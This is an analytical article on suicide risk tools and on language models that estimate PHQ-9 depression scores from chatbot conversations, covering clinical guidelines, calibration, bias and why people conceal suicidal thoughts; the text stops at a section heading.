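In its 2022 guideline on self-harm for England (NG225), the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises clinicians not to use risk tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. It also advises against sorting patients into low, medium and high risk for any of these purposes. Instead, it advises clinicians to ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

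NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, published in 2025, extends this advice to all mental health practitioners in England. It reports that of the 17 people who die by suicide in the UK each day, five are in contact with mental health services, and that staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact. NHS England concludes that prediction tools and risk categories don't work.

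If 80% of the patients who die by suicide had been rated low or no risk, the ratings could still be informative, depending on how many patients overall are rated that way. If staff rate 80% of all patients as low or no risk, the ratings are worthless, because those patients die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else. If staff rate 95% that way, the other 5% account for a fifth of the suicides and die at nearly five times the rate of the rest. In both cases, a service that helped only its high-risk patients would leave out most of the people who die.

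Research on people who have harmed themselves provides stronger evidence. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* reports that, in a 2017 multicentre study, most risk scales did no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings, and some did considerably worse. Restricting help to people rated as high risk would prevent fewer than a fifth of repeat self-harm incidents. The document also cites a review's warning that scales can give false reassurance.

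NHS England wants practitioners to work out with each person what is wrong, what makes them more likely to act on suicidal thoughts and what protects them, instead of relying on a score. Its example is Jamil, who attempted suicide after his business failed and has not ruled out trying again. He is more likely to act when he drinks, has a migraine or feels like a burden, and he is close to his brother. A PHQ-9 total includes none of these details, but he and a practitioner could use them to write a safety plan covering warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and how to keep dangerous items out of reach.

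### Two replies

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, argue that NICE had too little evidence for such firm advice. NICE's review of whether risk assessment helps or harms patients included only two studies. One compared how well emergency department staff and mental health specialists predicted repeat self-harm within a year, and the other made the same comparison between psychiatrists and mental health nurses. Neither showed what happens to patients when a service starts or stops using a tool.

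The review left out a large body of research on how accurately statistical models predict suicide and self-harm. The committee relied mainly on its own experience and did not recommend further research. Seyedsalehi and Fazel also object that NHS England took advice about people who had harmed themselves and extended it to all mental health patients without reviewing the evidence again. The US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense were more cautious in their 2024 guideline. They support screening with validated tools but treat the effects of prediction models as an open question.

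These are fair criticisms of how NICE reached its advice, but they don't show that prediction models help patients. Seyedsalehi and Fazel themselves oppose using models in clinics before researchers have tested them on new patients and measured their effects.

The second reply concerns the fair allocation of scarce care. Hart, Lignou and Fazel, in *Health Justice, Resource Allocation, and Age in Suicide Risk Assessment*, point out that services already turn people away or put them on waiting lists. Any way of choosing will leave out some people who needed help, so a tool only has to choose better than the present method. They imagine 1,000 patients, 10 of whom will die without treatment, and only 100 places. A test that finds 3 of the 10 is wrong about 97 of the 100 people it flags. Yet treating those 100 people would save three lives, while giving out the places at random would save one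 on average.

In the year after an emergency department visit for self-harm in England, men aged 55 and over die by suicide at a rate of 1,874 per 100,000 a year, compared with 309 for men aged 15 to 24. Yet older people are less likely to be referred to specialist services. Hart and colleagues argue that a tool could make clinicians account for this age difference in risk consistently.

Random selection is easy to beat, however, and the real alternative is clinical judgement. Hart and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 31% for clinicians predicting repeat self-harm, compared with 52% to 57% for a model that Fazel helped develop. Sensitivity alone doesn't show which is better, because a method that flags more people will usually find more cases. A fair test would have both flag the same number of people. Hart and colleagues accept that the effect on real decisions is largely untested.

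### When a chatbot offers more help

NICE's committee worried mostly that services would use low scores to deny care. A chatbot largely avoids this problem if it offers flagged users something extra and takes nothing away from anyone else. It also doesn't need to predict a death to justify asking about suicide. NHS England advises practitioners to ask about suicide openly, because asking doesn't plant the idea and often brings relief. But it warns that specific questions about thoughts, intent and plans are never enough on their own.

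Suicidal users can miss out on help if it depends entirely on a depression score. Suppose a chatbot shows a crisis number only to users with an estimated PHQ-9 score of 20 or more. A suicidal user with an estimate of 12 would not see the number, though the developer could easily have included it, and may take its absence as reassurance. There is little reason to limit access to a crisis number by depression score. Users should also be able to ask for a human without reaching any threshold.

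The argument from fair allocation does apply to human counsellors, because they are scarce. If 500 users are waiting and staff can speak to 50 in the next hour, somebody has to decide who comes first. A risk estimate could improve on first come, first served, even if it were wrong about most of the people it put at the front. The developer would still have to show that improvement and check which users were left waiting longest.

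NICE's and NHS England's warnings matter more for the most serious forms of escalation, which can harm the user. NHS England permits practitioners to share information without consent when there is an immediate risk to life, but cautions that contacting other people without careful thought may increase the risk if the person sees it as a breach of trust. A high depression score is far too weak a reason to take such a step, even if the step is described as "more help".

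### Two weeks of symptoms, hours of danger

Even an accurate PHQ-9 score would describe the wrong period for an emergency, because the questionnaire covers two weeks and suicidal states can come and go within a day. *Don't Miss the Moment* reviewed 23 studies in which people answered short questions on their phones during everyday life, and concluded that suicidal thoughts vary substantially over time. Factors that can make a person more able to act on those thoughts, such as a reduced fear of death, can also change from day to day.

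Estimates of how long a suicidal state lasts depend on how often researchers ask about it. *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (2023) estimated that a severe state of suicidal desire lasted 9.5 hours when people were questioned on the usual schedule, but 1.4 hours when they were questioned more often. High suicidal intent was, on average, shorter than high suicidal desire. An episode of 1.4 hours takes up about 0.4% of the two weeks the PHQ-9 asks about.

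Asking the PHQ-9 questions every day helps only partly. *Analyzing Trends in Suicidal Thoughts Among Patients With Psychosis in India* did this by phone app with 50 outpatients with schizophrenia, and defined an episode as a run of consecutive days with a score of at least 1 on item 9. Daily answers can show whether suicidal thoughts persist from day to day, but not how many hours they last on a given day.

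The PHQ-9 asks about the past two weeks, which leads to errors in both directions. A user whose crisis ended ten days ago may still score on item 9, while one whose crisis began an hour ago has no accurate answer to give, because the lowest option above "not at all" is "several days". The C-SSRS is more specific about intent and plans, but its standard screening version asks about thoughts over the past month, so a positive result doesn't establish that the user is in danger now either.

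A severity predictor trained on PHQ-9 scores, such as the one Tieleman and colleagues built, also covers a two-week period. A single alarming message at the end of a calm week may barely change its estimate, which is perhaps right for a two-week measure. The chatbot therefore needs a separate check that responds to individual messages.

The results for lifetime suicidal thoughts in the military clinics suggest that older information is still useful for less urgent decisions. A user who mentions an attempt from years ago may benefit from a referral and regular follow-up, even with no sign of danger now.

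A chatbot has an advantage over a clinic because it may be talking with someone during a crisis, when it can ask what they are thinking now instead of inferring it from their answers about the past fortnight. But the answer soon goes out of date. NHS England warns that many people who act on suicidal impulses may have had no plan or intention even minutes earlier. A user who truthfully denies suicidal thoughts at nine in the evening could be in danger by midnight, after closing the app. That is a good reason to help users make a safety plan while they are calm and to make sure they know whom to call.

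## How a language model estimates severity from a conversation

A chatbot that infers a depression score from conversation can't use the questionnaire's cut-offs unchanged, even for decisions that a depression score should guide, such as whether a user should see a doctor. The most detailed evidence comes from a model that Tieleman and colleagues trained on conversations with Ash. With a threshold of 20, the model misses 60% of the users who scored 20 or more on the PHQ-9 itself.

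### The model built on Ash conversations

The study covers 3,953 people who completed the PHQ-9 before their first conversation with Ash and exchanged at least 10 messages in their first week. The model takes that week's messages, both the user's and Ash's, as input and estimates the user's PHQ-9 total. The median user had 80 messages. For anyone with more than 300, the researchers used 300 spread evenly over the week.

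The researchers started from Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available language model with 27 billion parameters. Such a model normally ends in a layer that turns its internal representation of a text into a prediction of the next word. They replaced this layer with a "regression head", which turns the representation into a single number. During training, the model produced a number from each user's conversation, and the training procedure adjusted the model to reduce the squared difference between that number and the user's actual score.

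Only 125 of the 3,953 users scored below 5, while 81.8% scored 10 or more. To add more low-scoring examples, the researchers had a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate scores for users who had not completed the questionnaire, and kept 521 users with estimates below 10. Their own partly trained model then added estimates across the whole score range for another 1,892 users. These additions expanded the training set from 3,111 users to 5,524. The final system averages the outputs of two models trained on this larger set.

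The researchers tested the model on 422 users whose data they had kept out of training. Its average error was 3.98 points, compared with roughly 5 points for always guessing the average score of 16. Its estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.67, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The AUC for separating users above and below a PHQ-9 score of 10 was 0.88.

The invented labels helped less than you would expect from their number. Without them, the average error was 4.07 points and the correlation was 0.64. They helped more at the ends of the scale, cutting the error from 4.67 to 4.26 points when each severity band counts equally. But giving scarce scores more weight in training, with no invented labels, cut it almost as much, to 4.31.

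Slingshot AI funded the study, employs all the researchers, and has a commercial interest in selling this kind of monitoring. The conversations are private and the code is proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis. The "true" scores are questionnaire totals that weren't checked against clinical interviews, and an automated audit found that about a tenth of them conflicted with what users said in conversation.

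### What a group of unwell users does to the figures

At a threshold of 10, the model has a sensitivity of 0.92, a specificity of 0.64 and a positive predictive value of 0.91. The predictive value is high partly because 80% of the test users scored 10 or more, so flagging everyone would have given a value of 0.80. The table uses Bayes' rule to calculate the predictive value in groups with fewer high scorers, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

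| Share of users scoring 10 or more | Flagged users who score 10 or more | Unflagged users who score below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (the test group) | 91% | 67% |
| 25% | 46% | 96% |
| 10% | 22% | 99% |

The 25% row roughly matches the ChatGPT users studied by Sehgal and colleagues, among whom 195 of 766 scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. In such a group, more than half of the model's flags would be wrong. In the test group, the model's weakness is missed cases, since a third of the users it cleared had scored 10 or more.

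A positive result from the model multiplies the odds of a score of 10 or more by 0.92 / 0.36, or about 2.6. A positive PHQ-9 multiplies the odds of major depression by about 5.7. These multipliers apply to different outcomes, and a developer who infers major depression from the model's result adds the model's errors in predicting the score to the questionnaire's errors in detecting depression.

Tieleman and colleagues compare their result with a study in which GPT-3.5 read the diary entries of 91 users of a mental-health app. GPT-3.5 had a sensitivity of 0.62 and a specificity of 0.95, and they suggest that their higher sensitivity may suit screening better. However, Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0.56 for the Ash model and 0.57 for GPT-3.5, so most of the difference in sensitivity could come from the choice of threshold.

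### Copying a cut-off of 20

The AUC stays above 0.80 at every PHQ-9 cut-off from 3 to 24. The researchers present this as support for decisions at several levels of severity, but AUC measures only how well the model ranks users. The following table compares each test user's severity band with the band the model assigned.

| True score | Predicted 0–4 | Predicted 5–9 | Predicted 10–14 | Predicted 15–19 | Predicted 20–27 | Total |
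|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 1 | 18 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 29 |
| 5–9 | 0 | 31 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 54 |
| 10–14 | 1 | 13 | 46 | 23 | 9 | 92 |
| 15–19 | 0 | 7 | 35 | 54 | 24 | 120 |
| 20–27 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 56 | 51 | 127 |

The model put 183 of the 422 users (43%) in the right band and 88% within one band of it. But so few users had low scores that even putting everyone in the 15–19 band would come within one band for 80% of them.

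Suppose a developer wants to find the 127 users with severe symptoms, meaning a true score of 20 or more. A predicted score of 20 works badly as the threshold.

| Threshold on the predicted score | Severe users caught (of 127) | Other users flagged (of 295) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51 (40%) | 33 (11%) | 61% |
| 15 | 107 (84%) | 116 (39%) | 48% |
| 10 | 125 (98%) | 224 (76%) | 36% |

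Lowering the threshold to 15 catches another 56 users with severe symptoms and adds 83 false alarms. That is probably a good trade if the action is a suggestion to see a doctor, since 54 of those 83 users scored between 15 and 19 and would benefit from seeing one anyway.

### Why the estimates bunch in the middle

The model placed 84 users in the severe band, where 127 belonged, and only 2 in the minimal band, where 29 belonged. Training on squared error produces this pull toward the mean when a conversation leaves the score uncertain.

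If a certain kind of conversation comes equally often from users who score 14 and users who score 24 on the PHQ-9, the guess with the smallest average squared error is 19. That guess matches the group's average but is five points off for every user, and a hand-off threshold of 20 misses everyone who scored 24. More training can't fix this if the two groups' conversations look alike.

The size of the pull depends on the correlation. For an ideal predictor with a linear relationship to the true score, the average estimate for users with a given true score is

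average estimate = mean + *r*² × (true score − mean)

A correlation *r* of 0.67 gives an *r*² of about 0.45. With a mean of 16, users who scored 24 would get an average estimate of 16 + 0.45 × 8, or 19.6, just below the severe band. Users who scored 4 would get 16 − 0.45 × 12, or 10.6, just above the standard cut-off for depression. The real model shows a similar pattern, with an average error of 6.4 points for users in the minimal band and 5.0 in the severe band, compared with 3.1 to 3.4 in the three bands between.

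The estimates also tend toward the average score of the people the model was trained on. A model trained on Ash users would still tend toward scores in the middle teens in a product whose users are mostly well. Even in the test group, it estimated a score of 10 or more for 10 of the 29 users with minimal symptoms. That proportion is uncertain with so few users, but it gives little reason to expect false alarms to disappear in a healthier population.

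The model may also estimate change poorly. Clinicians generally treat a 5-point change on the PHQ-9 as meaningful, but the model's average error for a single estimate is close to that size. If the model shrinks changes within one person as much as it shrinks differences between people, it would estimate a real worsening of 5 points as only about 2. The study had only one questionnaire per user, so it couldn't test this.

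### Setting the threshold again

One remedy is to stretch the estimates until they are as spread out as the true scores. For a model with a correlation of 0.67, this means dividing each estimate's distance from the mean by 0.67. An estimate of 19.6 becomes 21.4, and roughly the right number of users end up in each band.

Stretching the scores makes them look more like PHQ-9 scores, but it doesn't change the order of the users, so it adds no information about who is ill. A threshold of 20 on the stretched scale flags the same people as a threshold of about 18.7 on the original one, so the developer could have moved the threshold instead. Stretching also increases the average error.

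A language model's estimates are too high for users with low scores and too low for users with high scores, so a developer cannot correct them by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. To find users with a true score of 20 or more, the threshold on the estimate should usually be below 20. To find those with a true score of 10 or more, it may need to be above 10, and Tieleman and colleagues suggest raising it to better balance sensitivity and specificity.

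Working out what each estimate implies about the true score is more useful. In the test group, the share of users with a true score of 20 or more rose with the predicted band as follows.

| Predicted score | Users | True score of 20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 73 | 3% |
| 10–14 | 126 | 14% |
| 15–19 | 139 | 40% |
| 20–27 | 84 | 61% |

These are probabilities, so a developer can compare them directly with its threshold for referral. A developer willing to make nine unnecessary referrals to reach one severely depressed user has a threshold of 10%, and should refer users with an estimated score of 10 or more. A developer who would accept only one unnecessary referral per correct one has a threshold of 50%, and should refer at 20 or more. The cut-off score therefore depends on how many unnecessary referrals the developer will accept, and need not match the start of the questionnaire's "severe"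 band.

The table also has to match the product's users. In the test group, 30% of users had severe symptoms. If the figure were 4% in another product, and the model made errors at the same rates there, an estimate in the top band would mean about a 13% probability of severe symptoms instead of 61%. A developer therefore needs questionnaire scores from a sample of the product's own users to build the table, and from a separate sample to check it. Even then, the table predicts a questionnaire score and can't show how many of these users a clinician would diagnose with depression.

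### Counting symptoms that people happen to mention

A language model could instead look for the symptoms of depression one by one and apply the diagnostic rule to the count. This approach appeals to clinicians because they can check each symptom against the words that support it. *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, 2026) tested it on 706 posts from each of two Reddit collections that already had severity labels.

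Three language models marked each of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms as present, absent or unclear in each post, and quoted the post for every symptom they marked as present. A post counted as severe if it showed at least five symptoms, the number the DSM requires for major depression. With this rule, the models found at most 1 of the 56 severe posts in the DepSeverity collection and between 3 and 8 of the 50 in DepSign, depending on the model. With Chen's own stricter rule, which required seven symptoms, they found none in either collection.

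The models mostly quoted evidence accurately, and at least 97% of the two larger models' quotations appeared word for word in the posts. The problem was that the posts mentioned few symptoms, on average fewer than one per post in DepSeverity and about two in DepSign. The models marked a symptom as absent in at most about 0.5% of judgements, so nearly every symptom that did not count was one the writer had not mentioned.

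The questionnaire avoids this problem by asking everyone all nine questions. If Ruth had written a post about lying awake and feeling hopeless, a reader would have found two symptoms, although her form shows eight to some degree. The cut-off of five is meant for answers to all nine questions.

The models found far more of the severe posts when they chose the severity label themselves. These are the counts for DepSign, out of 50 severe posts.

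| Model | Gives a label at once | Reasons about symptoms, then gives a label | Rule of five symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37 | 40 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 41 | 34 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 31 | 8 |

Some of this advantage comes from the models calling too many posts severe. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest of the three, labeled 444 of the 706 posts severe when it chose a label immediately. But counting symptoms also misses severe posts. In a further test, the models listed the nine symptoms before choosing a label, and missed 13 to 19 of the 50 severe posts. When Chen ignored their labels and counted the symptoms in the same lists, the rule missed 37 to 44. A count gives a passing complaint about sleep the same weight as a desperate one, whereas a model that chooses the label can consider intensity.

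Counting gives steadier results than the reasoning method. When Chen ran the two larger models a second time on DepSeverity, 105 and 132 of the 706 labels changed under the reasoning method, compared with 21 and 29 under counting with thresholds fitted to labelled posts. A user near an escalation threshold could therefore be flagged in one run and not in another, and a developer should measure how often this happens before deployment.

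Fitting the thresholds to 600 labelled posts lowered the DepSeverity threshold for "severe" to two or three symptoms. The rule then found 7 to 13 of the 56 severe posts, which is better than before but still poor. On DepSign, fitting raised the threshold to six symptoms for two of the models, and they found even fewer severe posts than before. The fitting procedure maximized overall agreement with the labels, and because only 7% of the posts were severe, it could do this while missing almost all of them. A developer who recalibrates a predictor has to specify which errors matter, just as a clinic does when it chooses a cut-off.

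The DepSeverity results deserve less weight. Its posts came from communities about subjects such as anxiety, homelessness and relationships, and none of those communities was about depression. Chen, who is not a clinician, read 25 of the posts labelled severe without seeing their labels, and 13 seemed to have no depressive content. The rule of five also failed on DepSign, whose labels look more trustworthy.

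### Asking instead of inferring

Asking the nine PHQ-9 questions can keep a chatbot from pulling its estimates toward the mean and from missing symptoms the user hasn't mentioned. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* tested this with 132 adults in the UK and China. They first completed the PHQ-9 online by themselves, then talked or typed in English or Mandarin for about 25 minutes with HopeBot, which runs on GPT-4o. A third of the participants asked it to explain a question or the scoring.

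The two scores were identical for 59 participants (45%), and the median difference was 1 point. HopeBot's scores were neither higher nor lower on average. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical, was 0.91.

Even so, 37 participants (28%) moved into a different severity band, because a one-point change is enough to move someone near a boundary. For the Ash model, the figure was 57%. An escalation rule tied to bands would therefore treat some people differently just because they had answered the same questions twice.

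The measured agreement is probably somewhat too high. Participants completed both versions in one session, always with the online form first, so they could remember their answers. Most were well educated and had mild symptoms or none, and only 14 scored 15 or more on the online form, so the study provides little evidence about people with severe depression. Nobody compared HopeBot's scores with a diagnosis. The researchers also excluded 59 of the 191 people who enrolled, mainly for incomplete or uninformative survey answers, and these people may well give a chatbot short answers too.

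Still, an average difference of 1.3 points is much smaller than the Ash model's average error of 4. If a chatbot needs a PHQ-9 score and the user is willing to answer the questions, asking them is better than estimating the score from conversation.

The argument for inferring severity from conversation is that many users are unwilling to fill in questionnaires. Tieleman and colleagues cite a review of eight remote health studies with more than 100,000 participants, in which the median participant stayed for 5.5 days. They also cite evidence that people who are more depressed at the start drop out sooner. A model can still estimate severity for someone who has stopped filling in the questionnaire, as long as they send enough messages.

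A chatbot could use the inferred score to decide who gets the questionnaire, and then apply the cut-offs to users' own answers. Among the Ash test users, 349 of 422 had an estimate of 10 or more, so a developer using that threshold might as well ask everybody. A threshold of 15 would reduce the number asked to 223, but 20 of the 127 severe users would not be asked. Estimating scores first would save more effort in a general chatbot, if the estimates worked there.

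### Other kinds of text

Estimating severity from chatbot conversations has not worked well so far. Sehgal and colleagues tried to identify ChatGPT users with a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more from their chat histories, and their best model had an AUC of 0.59. It found 49% of these users, and 34% of the people it flagged had a score that high, compared with 25% if it had flagged people at random. The researchers judged this insufficient for screening.

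Part of the gap between this result and the Ash model's arises because Sehgal and colleagues used simple statistics on categories of words instead of training a large language model. The conversations also differ. People go to Ash to talk about how they feel, while only 5.7% of the higher-scoring users' ChatGPT conversations, and 3.1% of the other users', were about mental health. The ChatGPT histories often covered a year or more, but the questionnaire asks about two weeks.

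Other kinds of writing fall between these two. The figures for clinical notes, Facebook and Instagram come from studies that Tieleman and colleagues cite. Each study had different participants and a different target, so small differences between the figures mean little.

| Text | People | AUC | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with Ash | 3,953 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Prescribers' clinical notes | 48,594 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
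| Instagram posts | 749 | 0.63 | – |
| ChatGPT histories | 766 | 0.59 | – |
| Facebook posts, White users | 868 in the whole study | – | 0.39 |

The best models for interview transcripts have average errors of 3.55 to 3.85 points on the PHQ-8, and the Ash model's average error on that scale is 3.76. But according to Tieleman and colleagues, a 2024 study by Burdisso and colleagues showed that many models tested on the best-known collection of interviews got their accuracy from the interviewer's scripted questions rather than the participant's answers. The Ash model could have a milder version of this problem, since its input includes Ash's replies as well as the user's messages. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT's replies alone carried some information about users' depression scores. A model that relies on one chatbot's way of replying may lose accuracy when the company updates the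 chatbot, even if its users stay the same.

### Who the estimates fit

The Facebook study, by Rai and colleagues, also found that a model trained on White users' posts predicted depression scores much better for other White users (a correlation of 0.39) than for Black users (0.13). The researchers suggested that depression may not show in Black people's language. In *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) replied that Facebook is highly public, and that people who face prejudice have particular reason to share distress only in private.

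If De Freitas is right, the gap might be smaller in private conversations with a chatbot, but that needs testing on such conversations. The Ash study reports accuracy by severity but not by race, and says that screening whole populations would require results for each subgroup.

Evidence from interviews is limited. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) compared an older type of language model with GPT-4o-mini on about 185 transcripts. The older model's sensitivity was 25 percentage points lower for African American participants than for White ones, and 71 points lower for Hispanic participants. GPT-4o-mini did better, particularly for Hispanic participants, but racial gaps remained, and instructions to treat everyone equally did not reliably narrow them. Only nine African American and three Hispanic participants counted as depressed,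 so one person could shift the sensitivity for Hispanic participants by 33 points.

The language of a conversation can also affect how severe a model rates it. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared severity ratings of equivalent posts in English and Chinese. GPT-4o chose the correct one of four levels 45% of the time in English and 43% in Chinese, but both it and Qwen3 were less likely to assign the higher levels in Chinese. A single threshold would then miss severely depressed users more often in Chinese than in English, and this would be hard to see from overall accuracy.

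### Anxiety and suicide risk

*Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, 2026) describes work at Kintsugi, a company that developed voice-based screening, to predict GAD-7 scores from speech. Participants recorded themselves talking for about a minute on a neutral subject, such as a favourite holiday or sport. A model that read only the transcripts had an average AUC of 0.74 across three GAD-7 cut-offs, and adding the sound of the voice raised it to about 0.77. The transcripts were surprisingly informative given the neutral subjects, but the text model's sensitivity and specificity were only 67% each at the point where the two were equal.

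The model's output only has to rise with the GAD-7 total and does not share its units, so Abramenko and colleagues calculated a separate output threshold for each questionnaire cut-off. Developers of chat-based predictors have good reason to do the same, because they then cannot mistakenly use the questionnaire's cut-off of 10 as the output threshold.

For suicide risk, a detector can look for what the user has written about suicide instead of estimating a severity score. In the Ash questionnaire data, 60.6% of users scored above zero on PHQ-9 item 9, which covers thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm in the past two weeks. A rule that escalated whenever a model inferred such thoughts in that period would therefore flag most of the product's users.

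In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested a detector of suicidal thoughts and self-harm on Ash conversations. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI. A language model judged each conversation four times, and the detector flagged it if at least three judgements were positive. Clinicians who did not know the results then read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6. The detector had flagged all 6 and 5 others, for a specificity of 99.2% and a positive predictive value of 55%.

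This is far more relevant to escalation than any threshold on a depression score, and the clinicians' judgements are a better reference standard than a questionnaire. But with only 6 cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%.

A larger check of 20,000 conversations tested a separate safety classifier that runs while users chat. Among the conversations the language model had flagged, the classifier detected 456. It missed another 80 that clinicians confirmed as genuine. Even if all 456 detections were correct, it found at most 85% of the genuine cases in that group. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, in which red meant "about to do it". The classifier detected nothing when the user later wrote only in the code.

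## What users disclose, withhold and misstate

The Ash user who wrote about self-harm in a colour code gave the safety classifier nothing to detect. Other users leave out symptoms or play them down, which makes their scores too low, or fill in a form without reading it, which can make them too high or too low. Moving the threshold corrects only some of these errors.

If everyone understated their PHQ-9 score by three points, a cut-off of 7 would flag the same people as a cut-off of 10 does when they answer accurately. But if 30 of 100 at-risk users deny every symptom and the rest answer honestly, those 30 look exactly like users who are well, so no cut-off can flag them without flagging the well users too.

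| What users do | Effect on the score | Does moving the threshold help? |
|---|---|---|
| All play down their symptoms a little | Too low | Yes, lower it |
| Some hide suicidal thoughts completely | Too low for those users | No |
| All are franker with a machine than in a clinic | Higher than in the clinic | Yes, raise it |
| Some answer carelessly | Wrong in either direction | No |
| Some joke, write fiction or describe a friend | Too high | Only by missing more real cases |
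| Many never mention a symptom | Too low | Partly, but asking works better |

Concealment also affects a suicide question more than a depression score. If Ruth hid the thoughts behind her single point on item 9, her total would fall from 14 to 13 and she would still screen positive for depression, but the only sign of possible suicide risk would be gone.

### "Not at all" before a suicide attempt

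More than a third of suicide attempts and suicide deaths occur among patients who answered "not at all" to item 9 of the PHQ-9, according to research cited by Ludman, Simon and colleagues (2018) in *Reevaluating Sensitivity of Self-Reported Suicidal Ideation*. These patients were not necessarily hiding something. Ludman and colleagues checked the records of 51 cases at Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health system, in which a patient was diagnosed with self-inflicted injury or poisoning within 60 days of answering "not at all".

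The records confirmed intentional self-harm in only 16 of the 51 cases (31%). In four more, the clinicians could not determine intent, and three had no records to check. Another 22 were not plausible self-harm, such as insect bites, allergy shots and drug side effects. The last six were visits for suicidal thoughts without an injury, or mentions of self-harm from long ago.

An earlier study in the same health system had confirmed about 90% of all recorded attempts. If 36 of every 100 recorded attempts follow a "not at all", and 31% of those and 90% of the rest are real, then only about 16% of real attempts follow a "not at all". This estimate is rough, partly because the 90% comes from records that used an older coding system. The letter covered only injuries, so it gives no reason to lower the figure for deaths.

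The letter also doesn't show what the 16 patients were thinking when they filled in the form. For *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation*, a psychologist interviewed 26 people from the same health system who had attempted suicide within 60 days of answering "not at all". Many said they had had no suicidal thoughts when they answered. Some of these had ignored the form's two-week period and described how they felt in the doctor's office. Ten had been drinking at the time of the attempt, and several of them described the attempt as completely unplanned. Others had hidden their thoughts on purpose.

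A "not at all" answer can be wrong because the patient concealed something, misread the question, or got worse after answering. Only concealment is a problem of trust. If the patient's state changed after an honest answer, the remedy is to ask again, which a chatbot can do far more often than a clinic.

### Why people hide suicidal thoughts

Roughly half of people with suicidal thoughts deny them when a health professional or researcher asks, according to a review of 22 studies by the psychologist Joseph Obegi, reported in Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021). In *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians* (2025), Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues surveyed 6,770 people in 12 countries who had ever had suicidal thoughts. The share who had ever hidden them from a clinician ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States.

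Fear of what happens next is a major reason people hide suicidal thoughts. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020) asked 66 psychotherapy clients why they had hidden such thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent named practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation, which they expected even for mild thoughts. Shame and embarrassment mattered less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled. In the Kaiser interviews, people also worried about stigma and clinicians overreacting, and one had wanted her providers to feel they were helping.

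People also answer differently depending on who asks. In *Who are the patients who deny suicidal intent*, 10.4% of patients disclosed to research assistants and 5.6% to clinicians. In one study from Obegi's review, nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Severe suicidal states can last only hours, so some of those thoughts may have passed, but that seems unlikely to explain all of the denials.

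These figures make direct questions look less dependable. In the earlier worked example, a chatbot asked flagged users about suicide and found 85% of those at risk, or about 1,080 of 1,275. If half of the 1,275 denied suicidal thoughts, the chatbot would find at most about 640. The hope is that people will be franker with a machine than with a clinician.

### Talking to a machine

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment on this question. Volunteers recruited through Craigslist talked to a virtual interviewer, an animated woman who asked about their lives and symptoms. The researchers told half of them that a computer ran the interview, and the other half that a colleague in the next room was watching and choosing the questions. Independently of what they were told, the interviewer was sometimes automated and sometimes operated by a human. The researchers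 excluded people who had not believed what they were told, which left 154 for the analysis.

People who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged and scored lower on a scale of impression management (presenting oneself favourably). Whether a human was really operating the system made no difference to either measure. One participant who thought humans were operating it complained about them listening in: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

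The effects were modest. The paper gives a difference in fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but its test statistic implies about 0.39, so the printed number is probably a mistake. The experiment also measured how people felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2014 companion article which found that people disclosed more personal details when they believed the interviewer was automated.

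Lucas and colleagues then tried the virtual interviewer on 29 National Guard members who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. Each answered three questions about post-traumatic stress on the official military form, on a confidential computer version, and in conversation with the interviewer. They reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form, though the analysis included only 24 of them. In a larger second sample, the difference between the interviewer and the confidential form was similar but fell just short of statistical significance. The interviewer also used slightly different wording and built rapport first, so the result does not isolate the effect of talking to a machine.

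*Utilizing a Personal Smartphone Custom App to Assess the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* (Torous, 2015) compared PHQ-9 answers given on a phone app with those given on paper by 13 psychiatric outpatients with depression. App scores were 3 points higher on average. The patients' average paper score at the start was 8.6, so a 3-point increase would put the average patient above the cut-off of 10. Nine of the 13 rated their suicidal thoughts at 2 or 3 on the app at some time during the month, and none did so on paper.

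Honesty is only one possible explanation. The app asked about the past day, up to three times a day for a month, so it had many more chances to record a bad day than two paper forms did. Torous had also told the patients that nobody would monitor their answers until they met their clinician at the end of the study. A chatbot that monitors answers for risk and acts on them can't promise that.

### What people tell chatbots

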